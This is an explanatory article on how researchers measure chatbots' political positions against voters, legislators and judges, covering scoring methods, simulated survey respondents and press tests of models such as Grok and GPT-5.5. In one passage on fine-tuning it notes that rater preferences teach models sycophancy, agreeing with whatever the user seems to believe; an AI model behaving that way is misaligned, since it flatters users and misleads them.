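# Do chatbots move public opinion to the right? Measuring a model's position against the population it serves

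## What does it mean to say that chatbots move opinion to the right?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about abortion, taxes and elections. Since at least 2023, researchers have asked them political questions to see where their answers fall between left and right. Some studies and commentators now report a shift to the right, either in the answers or in the views of the people who read them. Others find that most chatbots are to the left of the public.

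These reports need not conflict, because "chatbots move opinion to the right" can mean any of four things:

1. A chatbot's answers stand to the right of some group of people.
2. Its answers have moved to the right since an earlier version or date.
3. People who use it move to the right.
4. The opinion of a whole country moves to the right.

None of these claims implies another. A chatbot's answers can move right for years and still be to the left of public opinion. Its users can move right while a rival product's users move left, leaving public opinion overall unchanged.

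### Where a chatbot's political answers come from

Each of these chatbots is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge collection of text to predict what text comes next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes the model from the product people use, which adds further instructions and filters. The model, the instructions and the filters can each introduce a political lean.

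A model is first trained to predict the next fragment of a word in its training text. The training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. At this stage the model is poor at conversation. Timoneda notes that, given "What is the capital of France?", it is likely to continue with another question, perhaps about the capital of Germany. But it has already picked up the mix of opinions in its training text. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a think-tank study of seven chatbots, attributes their left lean partly to the large share of training text that comes from Reddit, whose users lean left.

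Fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the model on thousands of questions paired with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Human raters then rank several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind of answer raters prefer. Somebody has to decide what a good answer to a political question looks like, including which questions have a right answer and when the chatbot should decline to take a side. Raters also tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

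Some direct evidence suggests that fine-tuning matters more than the text. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked three models survey questions about US policy, using versions from before and after fine-tuning. The earlier versions were mostly near the political centre, while the later ones were all near the average strong Democrat. Three models are a small sample, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the example answers from the effect of the ratings. Fine-tuning also does not have to move a model to the left. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, fine-tuned versions of an OpenAI model on left-leaning, right-leaning and conciliatory text, and their scores on political tests differed accordingly.

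The last layer is the system prompt, instructions that the developer adds to every conversation and users normally do not see. In July 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, used it to tell the chatbot to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). Such a change takes effect immediately, without retraining, and the effect can be large. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which a business version of Grok, which ran without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. Outsiders can usually see only the final answer, so if it changes, they cannot tell which layer changed or whether anyone intended the political effect.

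### What left and right measure

The terms "left" and "right" go back to the seating of the French National Assembly during the Revolution. Broadly, the left wants more social equality, and the right accepts or defends more hierarchy and tradition. To measure a position, a researcher asks a set of questions (the instrument), scores each answer as more left or more right, and combines the scores into one number. A chatbot has a position in the sense that its answers form a pattern, as a legislator's votes do, whether or not it believes anything.

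A single left-right score often describes people's political views poorly. *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (Johnston and Ollerenshaw, 2020) separates an economic dimension, which covers redistribution, regulation and social insurance, from a cultural or social one, which covers national boundaries and traditional morality. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) examined surveys from ninety-nine nations and found that being on the right on one dimension more commonly goes with being on the left on the other. A voter who wants higher pensions and less immigration, for example, is on the left economically and on the right culturally. Averaging the two positions puts this voter in the middle, next to people who have no strong views.

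A chatbot can also move right on some issues and left on others. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a New York Times test in which more than half of Grok's answers had moved right after xAI's July 2025 updates, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left. "Grok moved right" is therefore a fair summary of its economic answers but not of its social ones.

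### An invented public of five people

Suppose a country has five citizens, and a survey places each on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). One is at −2, one is at −1 and three are at +1. The distribution of opinion is the number of people at each position. The average is 0. The median, which is the position of the middle person when all five line up from left to right, is +1.

Whether a chatbot counts as left or right can depend on whether it is compared with the average or the median citizen. One at +0.5 would be to the right of the average citizen but to the left of the median citizen. The midpoint of a scale may also differ from the median position of the public. Aldahoul and colleagues place the median American voter near 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, so a model at 0.4 would be left of the scale's midpoint but right of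 that voter.

A chatbot can move people in opposite directions while giving them the same answers. Suppose the five citizens use a chatbot at −0.5, which is to the left of the public by either measure, and a conversation moves each of them one fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position. The citizen at −2 moves right, to −1.7, and a citizen at +1 moves left, to +0.7.

Then the developer releases a new version at −0.3. The answers have drifted 0.2 to the right but are still to the left of the public. The effect on the country depends on who talks to the chatbot. The table shows the average opinion of all five citizens afterwards, which starts at 0 in every case.

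| Who uses the chatbot | Version at −0.5 | Version at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five citizens | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Only the two on the left | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Only the three on the right | −0.18 | −0.16 |

If only the two left-wing citizens use the new version, the answers to the four questions are that the chatbot is not to the right of the public, but it has drifted right, its users have moved right, and so has the country's average. The average moves right even though the chatbot is to the left of it, and the median citizen, who doesn't use the chatbot, stays at +1. If all five citizens use it, the average moves left, and some users move right while others move left.

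The top row is also easy to misread, because the direction of the shift depends on the comparison. The new version leaves average opinion 0.04 further right than in a country that kept the old version, but 0.06 further left than in a country that has no chatbot. Two newspapers could correctly report these as opposite findings.

The one-fifth rule is an assumption. A sycophantic chatbot might leave each person's views unchanged or strengthen them, and an ordinary conversation might have no effect.

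### Who makes each claim, and what would support it

Most measurements of chatbots' political positions contradict the claim that they are on the right. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 41 models with a survey of 60,000 Americans and found all of them on the Democratic side. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, summarises a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments and Gemini offered both sides. Grok is the closest to an exception. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test based on role-play, put it slightly to the right, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, and put the other seven models on the left. But zero in that test is the midpoint of a scale, so the scores don't show how far a model is from any actual people. To support a claim about position, a study has to put comparable questions to the model and a named group of people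 (the reference population) and report the difference between them (the gap). The choice of group can change the result. When compared with members of Congress, the models in the Aldahoul study spread across most of the space between the two parties, so some that are to the left of the average voter are to the right of the typical Democratic legislator.

Studies disagree about whether chatbots have drifted to the right. Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, reports a rightward shift in ChatGPT, and *Changing Tunes* reports a small one across models from three developers, but Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in any mainstream chatbot except Grok. To show drift, a researcher needs to ask the earlier and later versions the same questions in the same wording many times, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next and from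 day to day, even without an announced update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) lists possible reasons, including silent updates and fresh news that reaches the chatbot through web search. The researcher also needs to have started early because, as Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, nobody can find out today how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then.

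Finding out whether chatbots move users' opinions takes an experiment that randomly assigns some people to talk to a chatbot and others not to, and then compares their opinions. The chatbot's answers alone can't show this. Aldahoul and colleagues ran such an experiment with about 1,500 Americans. Models instructed to argue for one side moved people toward that side, whether left or right. Models without such instructions had no detectable effect, even though they had measurable positions of their own. That is a good reason not to infer a model's influence from its position. This result may not hold for every kind of use, since Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions.

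The closest real parallel to the five citizens is Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which reported that Grok nudged most people to the right but hardline conservatives toward the centre. His test used simulated users, which a critic in UnHerd (2026) called an unproven substitute for surveys of real ones. An experiment also has to record where each person started, because a finding that users "moved right on average" could come from a chatbot far to the right or from a centrist one with mostly left-wing users.

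Claims about public opinion in whole countries are mostly forecasts. Patrick Murphy, a technology executive and former Biden appointee, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a tool like Grok could "sway public opinion", which is a claim about what is possible. Burn-Murdoch expects chatbots in general to draw opinion toward moderate and expert views, which he calls "technocratising". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to an essay by Dan Williams. Testing either forecast would require all the evidence needed to test the claim about users, plus data on who uses which chatbot, how long any change in their views lasts, and what they would have read or watched otherwise. It would also require a dated record of the answers people received, to compare with opinion polls.

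Even if polls showed the public moving to the right at the same time as chatbots, they would not show which had influenced the other. The ChatGPT study that Desmarais describes suggests that the shift in the chatbot's answers might reflect a broader shift in society's political values, in which case the public would have influenced the chatbot.

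## How can a model's answers be compared with public opinion?

A survey shows what percentage of people chose each answer, while a chatbot asked the same question in a conversation gives only one answer. To compare the two, researchers have to decide what in the model corresponds to the public's distribution of answers, and which feature of that distribution to compare. They have made different choices on both points, and two reasonable choices can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

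### Matching the spread of answers

Much of the later work builds on a method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their test set, OpinionQA, consists of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The surveys show what share of the public, and of each of 60 demographic groups, chose each option. The researchers showed a model each question with the options labelled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They treated a model that gives A a probability of 70 percent as a population in which 70 percent choose A.

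They compared the two distributions using the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the smallest amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10 percent of the answers by one option costs 0.10, and moving them by two options costs 0.20. The representativeness score is

1 − W/(K − 1)

where K is the number of options. W reaches its maximum, K − 1, when the whole public is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The measure suits questions whose options have an order, because confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" costs less than confusing it with "strongly disagree".

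The table uses an invented question with five options, from 1 (furthest left) to 5 (furthest right), and three invented models. The last column is a second score, explained later.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 | | |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 3.25 | 0.875 | 0.66 |
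| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 3.65 | 0.875 | 0.81 |

W for Model A is the sum of the absolute differences between its running totals and the public's, with shares added from the left. The public's running totals are 10, 30, 60 and 85 percent, and Model A's are 0, 10, 70 and 95 percent. The differences are 10, 20, 10 and 10 points, so W is 0.50 and the score is 1 − 0.50/4 = 0.875. The two means differ by only 0.10 because Model A has too few answers at both ends, and those two errors nearly cancel in the mean.

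Model B always gives the public's median answer, 3. Its W is 0.95 and its score is 0.76. No model that always gives the same answer can score higher against this public, because the median has the smallest average distance to the public's answers.

Model C has almost the same spread as the public, but it is half a point to the right, and its score is the same as Model A's. A mirror-image shift to the left would also score 0.875. The representativeness score doesn't measure direction, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a chatbot is to the left or right of the public. That claim requires comparing means or medians.

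Matching the centre, matching the spread and giving one typical answer are therefore different goals. Model A matches the mean best. Model C would be the most realistic substitute for a survey of how many people hold extreme views. Model B would be useless for that, but it might be a sensible chatbot, since users usually want one answer rather than a random draw from the electorate.

Santurkar and colleagues applied the score to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The mismatch between the models and the American public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. One OpenAI model fine-tuned with human ratings behaved much like Model B, putting nearly all its probability on a single option, typically the one most common among liberals and moderates. The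 researchers called their dataset a probe rather than a benchmark, and a perfect score is not obviously desirable, since a model that matched the public exactly would also reproduce its prejudices.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance as the score. To compute that distance between distributions P and Q, first average them, option by option, into M = (P + Q)/2. Then

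distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

where the sums run over the options. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no option. The order of the options plays no part. If the whole public chose option 1, a model that always answered 2 and a model that always answered 5 would both score 0, whereas their Wasserstein scores would be 0.75 and 0. In the table, the Jensen-Shannon score puts Model C clearly ahead of Model A, although A's mean is much nearer the public's.

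Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model in three ways. With the questions as originally written, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the model how someone from a named country would respond, its answers moved toward those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect, and the answers to the Russian version stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

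Naming a country in the prompt made the model's answers more like those of people there, but partly through stereotype. About 31 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model, answering as a Russian, gave that option a probability of 73.9 percent. Its answers were also lopsided when no country was named. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will score badly against almost any country, so the ranking of countries is more informative than the level of the scores.

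Later studies made small changes to this design. *CultureBank* (2024) added a measure of how much the score varies between countries, because a model can reach a decent average by matching a few countries closely. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applied the method to Asian publics and weighted respondents so that the survey better reflects the population. Most of these studies compare only one question at a time, a weakness that *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out. A model could match the share of people who want lower taxes and the share who want stricter immigration rules, and still be wrong about how many people want both.

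### One scale for voters, legislators and models

Political scientists have a long-established way to use the pattern across questions. They assume that each legislator has a preferred spot on a left-right line, called an ideal point, and estimate it from the votes. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, set out the standard version. The probability that legislator i votes yes on bill j is

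P(yes) = Φ(αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the legislator's ideal point, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(−1) is 0.16, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. The bill's discrimination, βⱼ, sets how sharply the vote separates left from right, and its difficulty, αⱼ, sets how much support it gets from a legislator whose ideal point is zero.

With α = 0 and β = 1, a legislator at −1 has a 16 percent chance of voting yes and one at +1 has an 84 percent chance. If α is 1 instead, the chances become 50 and 98 percent, as for a bill that is popular nearly everywhere. If β is 0, everyone has the same chance and the vote carries no information about ideology. If β is negative, the left is more likely to vote yes.

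The formula follows from assuming that a legislator chooses between two points on the line: where policy would be if the bill passed, and where it would be if the bill failed. The legislator prefers the closer point, measured by squared distance, with some random error. Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the θ² terms and leaves a linear function of θ, written α + βθ. A legislator exactly halfway between the two policies is equally likely to vote either way.

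Researchers can't observe ideal points or bill parameters directly, so they use a computer to search for the values that together make the recorded votes most probable. The votes alone don't determine which end of the scale is left or where zero lies, so the researchers have to set both. For example, when Aldahoul and colleagues placed language models on the same scale as Supreme Court justices, they fixed Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side.

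To place a model on such a scale, the researchers asked it to vote on the same questions as the humans, including 1,221 floor votes in Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and added its answers as another row of the table. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House, a justice or a voter, and described the resulting positions as "role-conditioned". For voters they used a related technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that best spreads people out. That one dimension captured 32 percent of the variation in voters' answers to 46 policy questions, so it misses most of the differences between voters. The comparisons with House members, justices and voters each produce a separate scale, so scores on one can't be compared with scores on another.

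A central position on the congressional or judicial scale is weak evidence that a model has moderate views. Seo and colleagues describe how a standard method, which uses votes but not the reasons for them, ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69 percent of House Democrats because she had sometimes voted with Republicans against bills she considered too weak. A language model may end up in the middle because it often can't tell from a bill's description which side is which. Aldahoul and colleagues found that on Court cases, where the political direction is rarely obvious from the text, the models sided with the two parties' usual positions about equally often, as random answers would.

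Refusals cause a separate problem, because many tests force a choice. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models answer 105 political statements in their own words and used another model to sort the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They estimated the tendency to decline separately from the lean of the remaining answers. To calibrate the scale, they fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a Llama model. The ordinary versions often avoided the questions rather than leaning either way. Both models are old and the Llama model is tiny, so the finding is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Still, a test that counts a refusal as a centrist answer would give the wrong result for any model that declines often.

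### Comparing a chatbot with its own idea of a partisan

A model's answers can also be compared with its own impersonations of voters, without a survey. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, an online quiz with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They had it answer with no assigned role, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Because the answers varied, they repeated each version 100 times with the questions in random order, averaged the answers to each question, and resampled the 100 rounds to see how stable the averages were. They then tested how well the impersonated answers predicted the answers it gave with no role across the 62 questions.

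The model's default answers correlated at 0.96 with those it gave when impersonating a Democrat and at −0.12 with those it gave as a Republican. The correlation fell to −0.86 for a radical Republican, as one would expect if the default leaned left. On 62 questions without political content, the default answers agreed strongly with those of both partisans, so the labels alone did not produce the difference. In versions for Brazil and Britain, the default answers correlated at 0.97 with those given as a supporter of Lula, the Brazilian left's leader, and at 0.98 with those given as a Labour supporter.

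A correlation shows whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. If ChatGPT had agreed one step more strongly than its Democrat with every proposition, the correlation would still have been a perfect 1. The default answers correlated almost as well with the radical Democrat (0.94) as with the average one, so the method is good at showing which side a model leans toward but bad at showing how far.

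A bigger difficulty is that no actual Democrats or Republicans took part. The study compared ChatGPT's default answers with those it gave when impersonating them, and there is reason to doubt the impersonations. When the researchers had ChatGPT answer as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of a left-wing bias, but it is also evidence that ChatGPT was bad at impersonating people, a skill the main test depends on. The method can show that a chatbot's default answers are close to its own impression of the left, but measuring how far either is from real voters' views would require a survey.

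### The range of views a model will voice

The methods described so far assign a model a position or a distribution. A user may care just as much about whether a chatbot will argue for a view it doesn't give by default. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measured this for 27 models, using the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable to express.

Researchers asked each model to write short essays on the Political Compass propositions, first with no role and then in eight extreme roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. A separate model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated how much each essay agreed with the proposition. When the ratings were reduced to two categories, they matched the researchers' own on 90 percent of a sample of 248 essays. The ratings place each role at a point on the quiz's two-dimensional chart, and the eight extreme points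 mark out an area. A larger area means the model argued for a wider range of positions.

The positions a model would argue for covered anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 67 percent of the chart. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-v2 both had default positions very near the centre, but GPT-4 covered 45 percent of the chart and DeepSeek-v2 under 6 percent. Comparing only their defaults would make the two models look politically alike. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest range and a default well to the left. Few models would argue for strongly authoritarian positions, or for ones that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism.

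A small area can mean either that a model refused to write in the role or that it tried and did it badly, and the two can't be told apart from the area alone. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody asked ordinary people to write essays in the eight extreme roles. The area is therefore useful for comparing models with one another, but it doesn't measure how far a model is from the public.

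A single answer can also be judged by whether it presents the views that people actually hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of the views with human support that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that have human support. Suppose people hold four defensible views on rent control, and a chatbot presents three views, two of which are among those four. Its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. Validity is needed because a chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every imaginable position. Somebody still has to decide which views count as defensible. Two recent tests described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) leave part of that decision to the public. OvertonBench relies on human judgments of whether an answer represents a viewpoint, and PluralEval takes its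 list of opinions from online discussions.

### What a model answers and what it predicts

A chatbot can answer a question about gun control or estimate how Americans would answer it. These are different tasks, so a model could give far-left answers itself and still estimate the public's answers accurately. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar difference outside surveys. When models judged whether an argument would persuade a third party instead of themselves, they all shifted toward predicting that it would not.

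Studies can unintentionally mix up the two tasks through the method they use to get a distribution from a model. The letter probabilities that Santurkar and colleagues used are often much too concentrated on one option. Two common alternatives are to ask the question many times and count the answers, or to ask the model to write down percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the methods on a biased coin, where the right distribution is known, and found that stated percentages were much better calibrated than the internal probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated percentages for that reason. But a model that writes "55 percent of Americans would agree" is making a prediction about Americans. If the figure is right, it shows that the model knows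 public opinion, but it doesn't show what the model says when a user asks for its own view.

Asking a model to estimate the whole distribution of a group's answers can be much more accurate than having it answer repeatedly as a member of that group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions for twenty groups of Americans defined by race, gender and ideology. The direct estimate was closer to the real survey in 77 percent of the 1,680 pairs of question and group. When the model instead answered each question twenty times as a group member, its answers varied far too little, and in many cases all twenty were identical.

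Even a model's direct prediction of public opinion can be badly wrong, in a way that favours one political side. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign with nine model configurations' forecasts of the candidates' popularity. All nine overestimated how many voters had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, typically by 10 to 15 points, and two put the figure above 80 percent. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Web access did not reliably reduce the errors. A model that has learned from a lopsided sample of the internet could overestimate Harris's popularity without ever giving a pro-Harris answer of its own, so these errors do not by themselves show that the models support her. Several models refused to make a forecast, so the nine are not a random selection.

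Those models date from 2024. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended. It expressed each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would predict the result equally well. This number is r = V/G, where V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. On a question that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that is 10 points off on both options has G = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so it predicts the result as well as the answers of 24 people would.

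On the new polls, the models estimated public opinion about as accurately as a random sample of 7 to 49 people would. The best result would typically miss a 60–40 split by about 7 points, an error too large to detect most changes in opinion. On 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, which covered more countries outside the West, the models matched samples of 6 to 23 people. An earlier poll with the same question, usually about two weeks old, matched a sample of 286. The models improved when they saw real results from the same survey. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 went from matching a sample of 31 people to matching one of about 50 after seeing the answers to half the questions.

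Some subjects are easier to predict. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models predict well how much people in 125 countries think their compatriots support climate action. Predicting what people think others believe is one step further from the model's own answer about climate policy than predicting what people believe themselves.

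### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

Many studies put the same question to a model dozens or hundreds of times. The answers all come from the same set of probabilities, so collecting more of them gives a more accurate estimate of how that chatbot responds. Even 1,000 answers are not equivalent to a poll of 1,000 people, in which each person is drawn separately from the population and the range of their opinions can be used to estimate what the population thinks.

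Suppose 60 percent of the public supports a policy and a model answers "support" 80 percent of the time. If the model is asked 10,000 times, the result will be very near 80 percent, with a margin of error below one point. That margin is correct for the model's answers but far too small for an estimate of public opinion, which would be off by 20 points. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns of this false precision and proposes a way to limit the number of simulated answers so that the margin of error also reflects the difference between the model and real people.

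When Bang and colleagues had models play a panel of sixteen people, with a different character each time, the results were not consistently better than a direct estimate. Averaging two runs of the same model improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percent.

Using several models also helps little. On the older surveys, the sixteen models combined were as informative as answers from 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. They would have matched 207 people if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Several chatbots that agree about what the public thinks, or lean the same way when answering for themselves, therefore don't provide the independent confirmation that several polls would.

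## Where do current models stand relative to the public?

In the largest recent comparison with American voters, every language model tested is on the left overall. In a similar study in Brazil, four chatbots are to the left of the public on social questions and close to it on economic ones. In both countries, though, some models are to the right of the public on particular issues.

The American and Brazilian studies use voters' own answers to the same questions, so they measure how far chatbots are from the public. Researchers in Sweden, Denmark and Japan compared chatbots with political parties instead, and two American tests from 2026 rely on the testers' judgment of which answers lean left. These comparisons can show how chatbots differ from one another, but not how far any chatbot is from the typical citizen. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and developers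 have released newer ones since.

### American voters

Aldahoul and colleagues took their voter questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey. On the resulting scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, and all 41 models scored below zero. The furthest to the right were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. They were only slightly to the right of the average "weak" Democrat, someone who identifies with the party but not strongly, and to the left of the average woman in the survey. Several models, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

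The results for single issues are more mixed. Each model has a score on each of eight issues, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table shows how many of the 39 models with usable answers were to the left of, near (within 0.15) or to the right of the median voter.

| Issue | Median voter's score | Models to the left | Models near | Models to the right |
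|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.26 | 19 | 5 | 15 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 10 | 18 | 11 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 22 | 11 | 6 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 28 | 6 | 5 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Presidential orders | 0.17 | 26 | 13 | 0 |

On healthcare and government spending, almost every model was to the left of the median voter. On gun control, about as many models were to the left of that voter as to the right. The models differed most on abortion, where 15 of the 39 were to the right of the median voter.

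More models were on the right on questions from the 2024 edition of the survey. On a combined set of questions about guns and police, the median voter scored 0.08, while the most common score among the models was 0.72. On taxes, most models were at or to the right of the median voter's position.

Many models lean strongly left on some issues and strongly right on others. On the 2022 questions, Claude 4.6 Sonnet was slightly to the right of the average strong Republican on gun control (1.05) but to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare (−0.21). Mistral Large was close to strong Republicans on policing (0.84) but further left than strong Democrats on immigration (−0.46). GPT-4o came closest to being a consistent partisan, matching the average strong Democrat or falling further left on all eight issues.

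The issue scores are coarse because each depends on a handful of yes-or-no questions, such as whether to ban assault rifles. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have identical scores. One different answer can change a model's score a lot, so the pattern across many models is more reliable than any single score.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models can look moderate because their partisan positions on different topics cancel out, as they do for many voters. Their survey results support this only in part. They counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance of each model's answers. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is

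4p(1 − p)

which is 0 when every answer points the same way and 1 when the answers split evenly. The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82 to 18, almost the same as strong partisans at 0.61. The typical model's survey answers are therefore about as one-sided as a strong partisan's, with exceptions on a few issues.

### Members of Congress and Supreme Court justices

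The same models look much more moderate when compared with politicians and judges. On the main left-right dimension of congressional voting, they are spread across most of the gap between the two parties. In the Supreme Court comparison, all of them are to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderately conservative justices, and a few are to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal.

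The positions of the models at the ends of these scales may be unreliable. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the most conservative models in the votes on bills and among the most liberal in the voter survey. Its survey answers were extreme in both directions, at 1.92 on immigration and −1.23 on government spending. They were also unstable. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer as a voter, only about 19 percent of the questions produced a comparable pair of support-or-oppose answers. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, was at the liberal end of both the congressional and judicial scales, but its position could be mostly noise because its answers often changed when the researchers listed the options in a different order.

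A second dimension of congressional voting is usually associated with civil rights. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as more liberal on it than most Democrats, but their account is inconsistent. They put conservative attitudes at the positive end of the scale but place the models above the Republicans, which would make the models more conservative than the Republicans. Until this is cleared up, the voter survey is much better evidence of a left lean.

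### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots about political controversies and labelled each answer according to whether it gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of left-only answers for each:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
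| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya is a surprising entry because Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as built on conservative principles. Grok gave the most right-only answers of any model, including one on transgender rights, but it still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones. Gemini presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

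These percentages do not measure how far the models are from the public, because a left-only answer may agree with most Americans on one question and contradict them on another. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls that The Decoder cites. The newspaper's labels would not show this gap without the polls.

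The newspaper also told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions step by step. With the original instructions the results were close to the newspaper's. The left-only shares then fell sharply:

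| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critique calls a question "fringe" unless at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One fringe question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The newspaper counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would disagree with it. Dropping such questions makes the test fairer to models that side with a broad consensus.

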